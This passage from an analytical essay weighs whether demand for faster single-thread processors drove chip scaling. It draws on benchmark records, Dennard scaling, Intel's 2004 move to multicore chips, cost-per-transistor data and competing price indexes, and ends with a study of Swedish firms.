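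The study is good evidence that an increase in demand can reduce costs, but the equal split may not apply to chips. Wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, and Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far their results apply to products that go through successive designs. A company can get much better at making a processor by continuing to produce it, but much of the fall in the cost of computing came from new processors with smaller transistors. Irwin and Klenow found only weak evidence of learning across chip generations, which suggests that wartime learning rates would be a poor guide to that kind of progress.

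Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly research figures for each product. If research lowered costs while growing along with output and time, their method would attribute some of its effect to experience and some to the time trend. This matters more for chips because companies pay for research with money from sales. Cost reductions from that research should therefore count toward the effect of demand, but not toward the effect of practice in the factory.

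### Military and space purchases

Chips also had early customers who cared less about price than about what chips could do. According to Tuomi, Jack Kilby built the first chip at Texas Instruments in response to a US Army programme for stacking components in compact modules. Moore wrote that by 1965 chips were almost compulsory in new military systems, because some of these systems could not meet their reliability, size and weight requirements without them. The Apollo moon programme had shown that a complete circuit on a chip could be as reliable as the best individual transistors.

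These customers gave manufacturers a market while chips were still expensive, though they may not have driven progress for long. Moore often said later that the military was not an important driver after 1962, and the economists Mowery and Rosenberg gave the leading role to consumer chips. Governments have also helped chipmakers through subsidies, which can pay for a factory even if no customer wants a faster processor. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) finds that government support has been important to the industry's development and has consisted mainly of subsidies.

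Moore did not list serial speed among the military's requirements, but he did note that a circuit with smaller parts could run faster for the same power per unit area. The armed forces could therefore pay for smaller, lighter equipment and get faster circuits as well. In that case, demand for smaller equipment paid for faster circuits, whereas the claim is that demand for speed pays for smaller parts.

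### Tuomi's argument for supply

Tuomi argues that chip technology advanced largely independently of what end users needed, and that supply determined its development for about three decades. Manufacturers saw technology as the bottleneck and invested heavily in it, so chips improved faster than they would have if supply and demand had been better balanced.

In the early 1960s at Fairchild Semiconductor, Robert Noyce, who later founded Intel with Moore, promised to sell chips for much less than they then cost to make because he expected costs to fall quickly. This practice became standard in the industry. Tuomi describes manufacturers as creating markets instead of filling existing needs. When they had trouble selling their chips, new products increased demand, first calculators and digital clocks, then minicomputers and mainframes, then the IBM PC, and in the mid-1990s the web.

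Demand played a larger role in this history than Tuomi's summary suggests. Noyce's low price was meant to become profitable later, and the plan would have failed if too few customers had responded. Tuomi accepts that strong demand for chips came from a stream of inventions outside the semiconductor industry. Manufacturers could develop the technology before they knew who would use it, but they still needed customers to emerge.

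According to Moore, customers in 1983 were asking for three times as many chips as Intel had ever thought it could make. The whole industry built factories as fast as it could, but demand turned out to be about a third of what customers had predicted. Prices collapsed in late 1984 and 1985, and Intel laid off a third of its workers and closed about a dozen factories. It had a leading one-megabit memory chip ready, but producing it on a competitive scale would have cost about $400 million. With no prospect of profit, Intel left the memory business.

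Intel's decision shows how a fall in demand can stop a company from producing a new generation of chips. It had less effect on the industry as a whole, because other companies produced one-megabit chips. By 1988 the six largest makers were Toshiba, Hitachi, Fujitsu, NEC, Mitsubishi and Samsung. Customers for these chips were also paying for memory, so the episode is weak evidence about demand for serial speed.

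Tuomi connects the same slump with a stall in processor performance, and takes the stall as evidence that demand had begun to limit progress. After Intel introduced the 80286 in 1982, its processors got no faster, measured in instructions per second, for about three and a half years. But the stall began before the boom of 1983 and well before prices collapsed, so the slump cannot have started it. Tuomi's figures also follow the introduction dates of new processors, and a long gap between those dates could just mean that the next design took a long time.

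### Clock speeds after 1994

Tuomi's other contrary evidence does concern serial speed. The clock speeds of desktop computers began to rise much faster in about 1994. Tuomi suggests that operating systems and office programs needed more processing power, and that consumers then became interested in sound and video. Moore complained that many tasks took longer on a 196-megahertz Pentium running Windows 95 than they had on a 60-megahertz 486 running Windows 3.1, so people who wanted the new software had a reason to buy a faster machine.

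The timing fits the claim about demand, but Tuomi says only that the two developments "may be related". Tuomi's transistor counts fit the claim less well. Across Intel's Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families, transistor counts doubled only about every 54 months, compared with about every 22 months in the first decade of microprocessors. Such slow growth is odd if demand for faster processors was driving hardware scaling, because clock speeds were accelerating at the time. The counts leave out some of the cache for the Pentium Pro and Pentium II, which Intel put on separate chips, and this partly explains the slow growth.

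Supply-side changes could also explain the faster clocks, because the industry was moving to smaller transistors sooner. The industry roadmap, a shared plan for future generations of chip technology, set the timetable. A chipmaker cannot adopt smaller transistors until its suppliers have the right machines, and the suppliers risk heavy losses if they develop those machines long before chipmakers are ready to buy them. A common timetable lets both prepare for the same date.

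At a symposium reported in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), Flamm explained how the roadmap committee's move from a three-year to a two-year cycle in the late 1990s affected costs. If the cost of processing a wafer stays the same, doubling the number of components on it halves the cost per component. Doubling every three years lowers that cost by 21% a year, and doubling every two years lowers it by 29%. Flamm also suggested that Moore's law may have come true because the whole industry expected it to.

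Belief in the timetable does not fully explain the change, which Flamm attributed partly to competition and partly to what engineers were able to do. Randall Isaac of IBM told the symposium that the industry had found it easier than expected to start printing circuits with deep ultraviolet light, which allowed smaller features. Isaac also thought economics had been the main driver of denser chips, and that progress would slow or stop if making them was no longer profitable.

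Demand can affect the roadmap through competition, since a company that falls behind can lose customers. Those customers did not have to want serial speed, because smaller features helped makers of memory as well as processors. Isaac called the growth of memory density one of the basic influences on the industry's direction.

### The research needed to keep up the pace

Keeping to the timetable took more and more people. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They measure research productivity as the growth rate of transistor counts divided by the number of researchers. Because the growth rate stayed at about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level.

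This makes it hard to believe that technical progress would have continued at the same pace without more money. At the later level of productivity, the original number of researchers would have produced growth of only about 2% a year. Growth under constant funding would probably have been faster than that, because fewer researchers would have taken longer to use up the easier improvements. But a supply-push account still needs a source of money for the extra researchers, and the industry's growing sales are an obvious one.

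Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the fall in research productivity depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold over the same period. This objection bears more on whether ideas are getting harder to find than on the claim about demand, because keeping up the percentage growth took a larger workforce under either definition.

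The count of researchers matters more. Bloom and colleagues get an eightfold increase when they leave out research unrelated to semiconductors. Guzey and colleagues suppose that half of the remaining work went into other products, such as solar cells and sensors, which would reduce the increase to fourfold. If talented people had also moved into software, and the average researcher produced a quarter as many ideas as before, the increase would vanish. These last two adjustments are guesses, which Guzey and colleagues make to show how uncertain the estimate is. They still think it extremely unlikely that the effort needed for each doubling stayed constant.

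A larger research workforce is evidence that money mattered, but it doesn't show which customers supplied it. Research budgets could draw on sales of memory, processors and graphics chips. Bloom and colleagues' figures run until 2014, when companies were still paying for denser chips about ten years after single processors began to improve more slowly.

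## The record of single-thread performance

The longest record of serial speed comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation whose members include Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Since 1989 it has published sets of test programs, called suites, and manufacturers have submitted scores for their machines.

Most of the tests come from real programs and give the machine a fixed piece of work. The score is the time a reference machine needs divided by the time the tested machine needs. In an example from SPEC, the reference machine took 37,556 seconds to run a program that plays Othello and another machine took 2,956, so the second machine scored 12.7. The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores for the individual programs. In a suite of 13 programs, doubling the speed of any one of them raises the overall score by about 5.5%. Integer suites contain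 programs, such as compilers, that work mainly with whole numbers, while floating-point suites consist largely of scientific simulations.

SPEC intends the scores to depend on memory and the compiler as well as the processor, so a machine can score higher without a faster core. Automatic parallelisation is a particular problem for measuring serial speed. The compiler finds steps in an ordinary program that don't depend on one another and spreads them over several cores, which raises the score even though each core is no faster than before.

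### Two estimates for the 1990s

According to the National Research Council's *A History of Computer Performance* (2011), both integer and floating-point scores grew by more than 50% a year from the mid-1980s until about 2004, and more slowly afterwards. The council considers the numbers rough and notes that manufacturers often tune their machines for the tests.

*A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (Preshing, 2012) reached a similar figure from 5,052 SPEC integer results for 715 processor models. Preshing drew a line by eye through the results for common processors such as Intel's Pentium and AMD's Athlon. Along that line, integer speed rose 28-fold between 1996 and 2004, or 52% a year, but only 4.6-fold in the next eight years, or 21% a year. Floating-point growth fell from 64% a year to the same 21%.

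Manufacturers used automatic parallelisation so widely that discarding every affected result would have removed all Intel Core i3, i5 and i7 chips from Preshing's data. Preshing instead excluded the six test programs that seemed to gain most from it and recalculated the scores. The remaining programs may still have gained a little, but the trend looked much the same even with the six included.

Jones (2026), in Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s*, found much slower growth in the 1990s. Jones converted the integer results from five suites to a common scale and fitted a trend to each. The table gives both sets of growth rates as doubling times, calculated as ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the annual growth rate.

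| Estimate | Growth per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Preshing, 1996–2004 | 52% | 1.7 |
| Preshing, 2004–2012 | 21% | 3.6 |
| Jones, 1992 suite | 26.2% | 3.0 |
| Jones, 1995 suite | 25.9% | 3.0 |
| Jones, 2000 suite | 14.2% | 5.2 |
| Jones, 2006 suite | 13.9% | 5.3 |
| Jones, 2017 suite | 10.5% | 6.9 |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of machines. Preshing followed common processors, whereas Jones fitted a trend to the whole range of results. In the 1990s SPEC's results also included expensive workstations. Preshing found that some of these cost $10,000 or more and ran floating-point programs up to eight times as fast as ordinary PCs. As PCs caught up and replaced them, the average machine in the results would have improved more slowly than PCs did.

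A change in the mix of machines tested could hide a lot of growth in performance. In an invented example, half of a benchmark suite's first results come from workstations that score 4 and half from PCs that score 1. Five years later, every result comes from a PC that scores 8. PCs have become eight times as fast, a gain of 52% a year, but the geometric mean of all the results has risen only from 2 to 8, or 32% a year.

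The 2000 suite also stayed in use on both sides of the slowdown, so Jones's 14.2% averages some fast years with some slow ones. The conversion between suites matters less. Preshing multiplied old scores by a fixed ratio, which leaves growth rates unchanged. Jones fitted curves, and Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* gives the one that links the 2006 and 2017 suites:

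2017 score = 0.15 × (2006 score)^0.94

Because the exponent is below 1, this conversion would reduce a growth rate of 52% to about 48%. Unless the curves for the older suites were very different, the conversion explains only a few percentage points of the gap.

About 50% a year is the better estimate of how quickly the speed available to PC buyers grew in the 1990s. Goettler and Gordon found that PC processor performance doubled every seven quarters between 1993 and 2004, which is equivalent to 49% a year. Jones's lower figures describe the average machine that manufacturers tested. Growth fell by more than half by either measure.

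### Power, heat and clock speed

The slowdown began with heat. Hanindhito, Fathi and colleagues (2025), in *Technology trends in computing hardware and their impacts on high-performance scientific computing*, give the power that transistors use when they switch on and off as

P = C × V² × f

Here C is capacitance, which determines how much charge moves at each switch, V is the operating voltage, and f is the clock frequency. Nearly all of this power turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove from a few square centimetres.

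In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what would happen to these quantities as transistors shrank. Suppose a new generation of transistors is 1.4 times smaller in each direction, so that twice as many fit in the same area. Under Dennard's rules, capacitance and voltage both fall by a factor of 1.4, and the transistors can switch 1.4 times as often. The power per transistor is then multiplied by

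(1/1.4) × (1/1.4)² × 1.4 = 1/1.96

which is about half. There are twice as many transistors, so each square centimetre gives off the same heat as before while the clock runs 40% faster. For as long as this worked, chipmakers got higher clock speeds almost as a by-product of making transistors smaller.

Dennard scaling depended on the operating voltage falling as transistors shrank. A transistor turns on only when its gate voltage exceeds a threshold, so designers who lower the operating voltage must also lower the threshold. A lower threshold lets more current leak through transistors that should be off. This leakage uses power even when a transistor is not switching, and in very small transistors it matters about as much as the power used for switching. By the mid-2000s, designers could no longer reduce the voltage in step with transistor size.

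If the voltage stays fixed, capacitance still falls by a factor of 1.4, but a clock running 1.4 times as fast cancels the saving, so each transistor uses as much power as before. Doubling the number of transistors per square centimetre then doubles the heat. Even at the same clock speed, heat per square centimetre rises by about 40% per generation if all the transistors keep switching, and leakage adds to that.

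Forecasters expected the Pentium 4's design to reach 10 gigahertz by 2005. At 3.8 gigahertz it already produced 105 watts per square centimetre, a power density that Hanindhito and colleagues compare to that of a nuclear reactor's core. In the National Research Council's data, processors' power use and clock speed rose exponentially for years and then levelled off.

### Instructions per cycle and slow memory

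Designers could also make a core faster by having it run more independent instructions in each clock cycle, but Hanindhito and colleagues report that this brought diminishing returns by the early 2000s. Most programs contain a limited number of nearby instructions that can run at once, and the circuits that detect them use power and chip area even when there are none.

Memory also limited single-thread performance. Suppose a program spends half its time computing and half waiting for data from memory. Doubling the clock speed halves only the computing time, so the program runs 1.33 times as fast. Doubling it again makes the program 1.6 times as fast as it was originally, even though the clock is four times as fast and the chip produces much more heat. Moving data between chips and memory was also difficult because the number of transistors on a chip grew much faster than the number of pins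 connecting it to other components.

Several slower cores could do more work than one fast core using the same power. A higher clock speed generally needs a higher voltage, and if the two rise in proportion, power rises with the cube of clock speed. A core slowed to 80% of its original speed then uses about half as much power (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Two such cores use about as much power as the original one and have 1.6 times its throughput, but a program that can use only one of them runs 20% slower.

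### Intel's change of plan in 2004

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, its next single-core desktop processor, and Jayhawk, a similar chip for servers. Computer manufacturers had been preparing to use both chips. *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips* (InternetNews, 2004) also reports that Intel had already reassigned the engineers and planned to move most of its processors to two cores by 2005.

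Intel's spokesman Bill Kircos told eWeek that the company could bring out dual-core chips sooner than planned, which made Tejas and Jayhawk unnecessary. IT World Canada reported that Kircos also denied that engineering or manufacturing difficulties were behind the decision, and noted reports that both chips used even more power than Intel's newest Pentium 4. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), a summary of a New York Times article, reports that Intel acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall". In the same summary, Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, says that "classical scaling is dead".

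Gordon Haff, an analyst quoted by InternetNews, thought that Intel could most likely have solved the problems with a faster single core, but that it had become confident two cores were a workable alternative. On this view, raising serial speed further was still possible but had become a poor use of engineering effort and power. In October Intel also gave up plans for a 4-gigahertz Pentium, according to reports cited by Silicon Semiconductor. Intel's fastest processor at the time ran at 3.6 gigahertz.

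In September 2004, Intel's president, Paul Otellini (2004, *Keynote Transcript*), committed the company to using multiple cores in all its future designs. He expected dual-core chips to make up more than 40% of desktop and more than 70% of laptop shipments by the end of 2006. He also forecast record worldwide microprocessor sales for 2004, so a lack of customers does not seem to be why Intel changed course.

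Otellini spent part of the speech explaining why ordinary users would need parallel processors. The examples were mostly tasks that PCs could not yet do well, such as searching video and modelling interest rates. Intel was offering more cores because it could make them, and it hoped programmers would find uses for them.

### Where later gains came from

Single cores kept improving after clock speeds stalled. In Preshing's data, a Pentium 4 from February 2004 ran at 3.2 gigahertz and scored 8.1, while a Pentium G850 from June 2011 ran at 2.9 gigahertz and scored 31.7. The newer chip was 3.9 times as fast and did about 4.3 times as much work per clock cycle. Part of this gain came quickly, when Intel abandoned the Pentium 4's design, which had relied on a very fast clock. A Core 2 Duo from 2006 scored 41% higher than the 2004 chip at little more than half the clock speed.

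Larger caches helped because the core waited for memory less often. Otellini told the 2004 audience that Intel was putting two megabytes of cache on a single processor, as much as the entire memory of a PC in 1990. When a program could continue in two ways, the processor predicts which one it will take and starts work before the outcome is settled. A wrong prediction wastes that work, so better branch prediction also helped by reducing lost cycles. Designers also built wider cores, which can start more instructions in each cycle. Wider cores benefit from accurate branch prediction because it gives them more instructions to choose from.

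Jones tried to measure what mattered most in 9,161 integer results from 2017 to 2024. The fitted equation was

score = (memory bandwidth)^0.72 × (clock frequency)^0.2 × a constant for each processor family

Memory bandwidth is how much data memory can deliver per second. The fastest memory in the sample had about 2.7 times the bandwidth of the slowest, a difference that would roughly double the score. Clock speeds varied by about as much, from 1.7 to 4.7 gigahertz, but that difference would raise the score by only about 22%.

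The equation probably overestimates the effect of faster memory. It has one constant for each processor family name, and Intel kept names such as Xeon Gold through several generations of chips while memory was also getting faster. Bigger caches and better branch prediction in the later generations would then look like effects of memory bandwidth. Jones suspected that larger caches account for most of the improvement in processors but had not yet tested this.

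The sample is also limited because about 99% of the results came from Intel's Xeon and AMD's EPYC lines, which are mainly server chips. Only seven came from AMD's Ryzen desktop line. Server chips often have lower clock speeds in exchange for more cores, so Jones's figure of 10.5% a year for the 2017 suite mostly describes servers and may understate the gains in laptops and phones.

### Chips of 2025 and 2026

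Geekbench, a commercial test that owners and reviewers can run themselves, has the most results for the newest consumer chips. Khullar (2026), in *Geekbench 7 introduces biggest overhaul yet*, reported the release of the current version in July 2026. In September, a result for Apple's A20 Pro phone processor set a single-thread record of 4,006. Tom's Hardware's *Apple's A20 Pro shatters Geekbench 7 single-core record* (2026) reports that this is up to 32% higher than the scores of leading desktop processors from Intel and AMD. The table adds a score per gigahertz to the figures for the last five generations of Apple's phone chips.

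| Chip | Year | Highest clock speed (GHz) | Single-thread score | Score per GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 Bionic | 2022 | 3.46 | 2,405 | 695 |
| A17 Pro | 2023 | 3.77 | 2,641 | 701 |
| A18 Pro | 2024 | 4.00 | 3,082 | 771 |
| A19 Pro | 2025 | 4.26 | 3,249 | 763 |
| A20 Pro | 2026 | 4.93 | 4,006 | 813 |

The score rose by 67% in four years, or 13.6% a year. Clock speed rose by 42% and work per cycle by only 17%, so most of the gain came from the clock, unlike in the years after 2004. Like Apple, Qualcomm has raised clock speeds, and its newest phone chip runs at up to 5 gigahertz, according to La Rocco in *Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 im Benchmark*. That is only about 40% faster than Intel's fastest clock in October 2004.

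Apple's computer chips have a slightly longer record, from the M1 of 2020 to the M6 of 2026. The M1 scores 2,191 in Geekbench 7 and the M6 scores 4,004, according to bpetrynski's *Apple M1 to M6 benchmarks* (2026). MacRumors' *M6 Chip Benchmark Surfaces Ahead of New Mac Mini Launch Next Week* (2026) reports that the M6 first appeared in the Geekbench database in September. Over those nearly six years, scores rose about 11% a year in Geekbench and about 12% in Cinebench, another test. At those rates, single-thread performance doubles every six or seven years.

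Other new chips have scores from the previous version, Geekbench 6, which uses a different scale:

- The A20 Pro scored 4,719 in an early result, which Tom's Hardware's *Apple's new A20 Pro smartphone chip around 25% faster than its predecessor* (2026) treats cautiously as a single sample.
- Apple's M5 Max scored about 4,260, roughly 9% more than the M4 Max, as Notebookcheck reported.
- Qualcomm's Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme, a laptop chip, scored 4,033. PC Gamer compared it with 3,048 for AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 and just under 3,000 for Intel's Panther Lake.
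- An unreleased AMD laptop chip with the company's next core design, Zen 6, scored 3,329 while running at 5.4 gigahertz, according to Khan (2026), in *AMD Medusa Point 10-Core "Zen 6" CPU Beats Strix Point*.

The AMD sample ran at a higher clock speed than the A20 Pro but scored about 30% lower, so Apple's lead comes from doing more work in each cycle. Individual leaked results can be wrong by several percent or more, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to one lucky run.

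By a rough calculation, mainstream processors would have become nearly 10,000 times as fast between 2004 and 2026 if they had kept improving at their 1996 to 2004 pace. Growth of 21% a year until 2012 and 10.5% a year after that makes them about 19 times as fast instead. The 10.5% rate comes mostly from servers, but using Apple's 13.6% would raise the total only to about 27 times.

### PassMark's fall and the new SPEC suite

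In early 2025 the benchmarking company PassMark reported that average processor performance had fallen for the first time in about 20 years. Scores fell 0.5% for desktops and 3.4% for laptops, based on about 47,800 desktop and 25,500 laptop results (TechSpot, 2025). In 2024 they had risen 9.5% and 13.9%. TechSpot suggested that Intel's and AMD's processors might have reached a plateau.

PassMark's figures are weak evidence for that. They average whatever machines people chose to test, and they measure overall processor performance, not the speed of a single thread. If more owners of cheap laptops run the test, the average falls even if the best processors are no slower. PassMark mentioned cheaper hardware, background software and the move to Windows 11 as possible causes, and the fall appeared only on Windows. Chips released since then have continued to set higher single-thread scores.

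SPEC's own record has another break at 5 May 2026, when SPEC (2026) released SPEC CPU 2026, a new set of suites with 52 tests in place of 43. It planned to stop accepting results from the 2017 version six months later. In early trials by ServeTheHome, machines scored about half as high on the new suites as on the old ones. SPEC gives no formula for converting between the two, so researchers who want to extend Jones's series will have to run both versions on the same machines and estimate a conversion themselves.

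The integer speed suite has also become less useful for measuring serial speed. SPEC added more parallel work to it to make use of processors with many cores, and testers may choose how to divide the work. A machine with more cores can therefore get a higher "speed" score without a faster core. The throughput suite is now a cleaner test of serial speed, because each copy of a program uses only one thread and testers can run a single copy.

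## Chip density and prices after serial speed slowed

Intel kept shrinking transistors at the same pace for ten years after it stopped pursuing ever higher clock speeds. Byrne and colleagues measured how long the company took to make the smallest features on its chips 30% narrower, which roughly halves the area they occupy. Each such reduction took an average of 1.9 years, both from 1994 to 2004 and from 2004 to 2014. If demand for serial speed had been the main source of funding for scaling, the pace should have dropped after 2004.

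The schedule did slip later. Manufacturers name each generation of chip technology after a length in nanometres. Intel's 14-nanometre generation arrived in 2014. According to Flamm, its 10-nanometre generation arrived more than five years later, in late 2019, about two years behind Intel's forecast.

### Density and cost per transistor

Flamm splits the cost of making a transistor into two parts:

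cost per transistor = cost of processing each square millimetre of silicon × area per transistor

Intel published both parts in 2015, setting each to 1 for its 130-nanometre generation.

| First product | Generation (nanometres) | Processing cost per mm² | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2004 | 90 | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 2006 | 65 | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
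| 2008 | 45 | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2010 | 32 | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2012 | 22 | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2014 | 14 | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Between 2004 and 2014, the number of transistors per square millimetre rose roughly fifteenfold, doubling about every 2.6 years. Features shrank faster than that, but more complicated wiring between transistors took up some of the space saved. Processing costs more than doubled. Chipmakers had previously held these costs down by occasionally moving to larger wafers. Intel expected to do so again at 22 nanometres, but that move never happened. Even so, the cost per transistor fell by about 17% a year.

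These figures need some caution because Intel had given its shareholders a different history three years earlier. In the 2012 version, the cost per transistor fell by about 30% a year until 2007 and by about 18% a year after that. In the 2015 version, it fell by only 12% to 18% a year from 2001 to 2012, then by 19%. Flamm thinks Intel had switched from measuring the density of real chips to a theoretical measure that ignores some of the space taken by wiring. Flamm also finds it odd that area per transistor fell by exactly 38% in each generation down to 22 nanometres, which looks more like a trend line than measurements. But in both versions, transistors kept getting cheaper well after 2004.

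The delay to Intel's 10-nanometre generation slowed the cost decline even more. Intel had forecast that 10-nanometre transistors would cost 41% less than 14-nanometre ones. If they had arrived on time in 2017, the cost would have fallen by 21% a year. Spread over the actual wait, the same saving comes to 9.7% a year. Flamm's cost figures end there, so they cover only the first fifteen years after serial speed slowed.

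Companies that made fewer chips than Intel had trouble sooner. From about 2012, firms that design chips but pay foundries (contract manufacturers) to make them complained that new generations no longer lowered the cost per transistor. Samsung's head of foundry marketing said this cost had risen at 14 nanometres. The graphics-chip designers Nvidia and AMD skipped a generation and stayed with 28-nanometre technology for five years.

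Production volume explains much of the difference. To print circuits on a wafer, a factory needs a set of photomasks, patterned plates specific to one chip design. A set cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nanometres and an estimated $10 million to $18 million at 14 nanometres. A $14 million set adds $2,800 to the cost of each wafer if it is used for 5,000 wafers, but $28,000 if it is used for only 500. The higher figure is at least about three times the cost of processing the wafer. Intel was selling perhaps 300 to 400 million processors a year in 2014, often making dozens of models from a single design, so masks added very little to the cost of each processor.

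Demand strongly affected the cost of a transistor in these years, but the saving depended on how many copies of a design sold, not on whether customers wanted serial speed, low power or more cores.

### Why the price indexes disagree

The official US index of microprocessor prices shows a much sharper slowdown in price declines. Flamm calculates that it fell by about 48% a year from late 1999 to early 2005, 38% a year from then until late 2007, 11% a year until late 2011 and 3% a year until early 2015. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then stopped publishing the index, apparently for confidentiality reasons.

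Thompson and Spanuth, who used the official index in their model of specialised chips, put the gain in performance per dollar at 48% a year for 2000 to 2004 and 8% a year for 2008 to 2013. They may have read a 48% fall in price as a 48% gain. A 48% fall in the price of a given level of performance raises performance per dollar by about 92% (1/0.52 − 1), so if they made this mistake, growth in performance per dollar slowed even more than they thought.

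Economists disagree about whether this slowdown was real. Flamm finds it in several kinds of chip, but Byrne and colleagues find none in processor prices before 2013. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, conclude that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, once graphics chips and cloud services are included. The table gives the estimated fall in price each year, with Coyle and Hampton's figures converted from logarithms to percentages.

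| Estimate | Early 2000s | After serial speed slowed | Latest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 48% (1999–2005) | 38% (2005–07), 11% (2007–11) | 3% (2011–15) |
| Flamm, Intel desktop processors | 50% (2001–04) | 10% (2004–06), 35% (2006–09) | 13% (2009–10), 3.5% (2010–14) |
| Byrne and colleagues, Intel desktop processors | 42% (2000–04) | 46% (2004–09) | 42% (2009–13) |
| Coyle and Hampton, processors only | 36% (2000–05) | 19% (2005–15) | 3% (2015–22) |
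| Coyle and Hampton, with heavy use of graphics chips | 36% (2000–05) | 19% (2005–15) | 17% (2015–22) |

The official index seems to have been a matched-model index, which follows the price of each chip from month to month. Suppose Intel sells a chip for $200 and then releases one twice as fast at the same price. In the early 2000s it would have cut the price of the old chip, perhaps to $100, and a matched-model index would have recorded a 50% fall. If Intel instead keeps the old chip at $200 until discontinuing it, no individual price changes and the index stays flat, even though $200 now buys twice the speed.

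Intel cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch. It did the same for about 60% of the chips it introduced from 2004 to 2009, and for about 20% of later ones. Byrne and colleagues couldn't tell whether Intel was really charging more for older chips or giving large customers unpublished discounts.

To avoid the problem, they used only prices from a chip's first year on sale and adjusted them for its SPEC benchmark scores. This compares new chips with new chips and counts performance gains however Intel achieved them. Flamm objects that most chips sell best after their first year. Chips with SPEC scores also fell in price faster than chips without them. But Flamm's main objection is that a benchmark score leaves out other features that affect prices. When Sawyer and So added such features, they estimated a far smaller fall in prices after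 2009.

Flamm uses an invented market to show that leaving features out of a price regression can exaggerate a fall in prices. In the example, the price of a chip of fixed quality drops by $10 between two periods. A regression that includes all but one of the relevant features estimates this drop correctly, but one that includes only speed estimates it at $75. The example doesn't measure how large the error was for Intel's chips.

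Flamm's own regression can err in the other direction, by understating price declines. It compares prices in neighbouring months and gives each family of chip designs its own constant. When a new family appears, its constant absorbs any difference in price or performance from the old one. If Intel sells a better design at the old price and doesn't change the prices of its older chips, the regression records little or no fall, much as a matched-model index would. That may be why Flamm's regression and matched-model indexes are similar in most years.

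Flamm checked for hidden discounts by comparing list prices with internet retail prices for 163 Intel processors from 2000 to 2010. Their relationship did not change after 2006, so flatter list prices seem to have meant flatter retail prices. However, the data end just before Intel began to hold its list prices almost fixed. The check also does not address the larger problem that a matched-model index can miss an improvement even when customers pay list price.

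A rough calculation gives an answer between the two. Byrne and colleagues report that the average list price of newly introduced chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013, with no sign of slowing towards the end. Flamm finds that integer speed scores for Intel's desktop processors rose by 33% a year from 2000 to 2004 and by 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. Dividing price by speed implies that the cost of a given amount of single-thread performance in a new chip fell by about 33% a year before the slowdown (0.89/1.33 ≈ 0.67) and about 24% a year after it (0.89/1.17 ≈ 0.76). The average price could have fallen partly because Intel introduced more cheap models, so 24% may be too high. But these figures are hard to reconcile with a fall of only 3% a year.

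### Adding graphics chips and cloud services

Coyle and Hampton divided the price of each processor by its SPEC score and found that the decline in this ratio slowed clearly after both 2005 and 2015. They then combined processors with graphics chips, whose cost per calculation fell by about 28% a year from 2006 to 2015 and by 17% a year from 2015 to 2022. They had no figures for how much work had moved from processors to graphics chips, so they tried several assumptions. The combined cost fell by 17% a year from 2015 to 2022 if graphics chips made up half the total by 2022, but by only about 4% a year if they made up 5%.

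This choice of weights mostly affects the years after 2015. Coyle and Hampton write that the decline in costs did not slow until the mid-2010s, but in their own estimates the rate of decline roughly halves after 2005, whatever weight they give to graphics chips. With the heaviest weight, almost all the slowdown comes in 2005 rather than 2015. Their cloud figures begin in 2010, so they can't show whether the decline slowed in 2005. Those figures track what British customers paid to rent computers from Amazon, adjusted for performance, and the steepest fall came around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market.

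An index that includes graphics chips is a reasonable measure of the cost of computation in general, but not for someone whose work is serial, because a cheaper graphics chip does not help them. Coyle and Hampton's integer speed series comes closest to measuring what that person buys. The cost of integer speed fell by 22% a year from 2000 to 2005, 13% a year from 2005 to 2015 and about 5% a year after that, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the decline slowed.

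The decline in memory prices also slowed or stopped, although people do not buy memory chips for their serial speed. Flamm reports that Korean export prices for DRAM fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by 2% a year until 2016. The decline in flash memory prices slowed from 27% a year to 13%. Foundries' quality-adjusted prices for finished wafers fell by 16% in 2005 but only 8% in 2010. Memory makers and processor makers were both finding it harder to save money by shrinking components, which points to a shared manufacturing problem. Weaker demand for faster processors can't easily account for all of these price changes.

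Competition had also changed in both markets. By 2011, three companies sold 80% to 90% of the world's DRAM, and Intel was trying to raise its profit margins while AMD was weak. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel had already warned against using changes in chip prices to measure technical progress, even over fairly long periods.

### Multicore chips and Swedish firms

The switch to multicore chips also gives some idea of how much serial speed had been worth to businesses. After 2004, a firm's old programs gained much less from a new computer unless they could divide their work among several cores. Thompson's *Moore's Law goes Multicore* uses this difference to compare Swedish firms from 2001 to 2007. The switch surprised most of these firms, since Intel had said in 2002 that its chips would reach 10 gigahertz.

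Thompson, the economist who later wrote with Spanuth, had telephone survey data on the software used at 6,600 Swedish workplaces, though only about 35% of the sample had complete enough accounts for the full analysis. To find out how parallel the software was, he asked about 300 computer scientists in universities and industry to rate each type of program on a seven-point scale, and about a fifth replied. Accounting and antivirus programs scored fairly high, and web browsers and compilers scored lower. A workplace's score was the simple average for the types of software it used.

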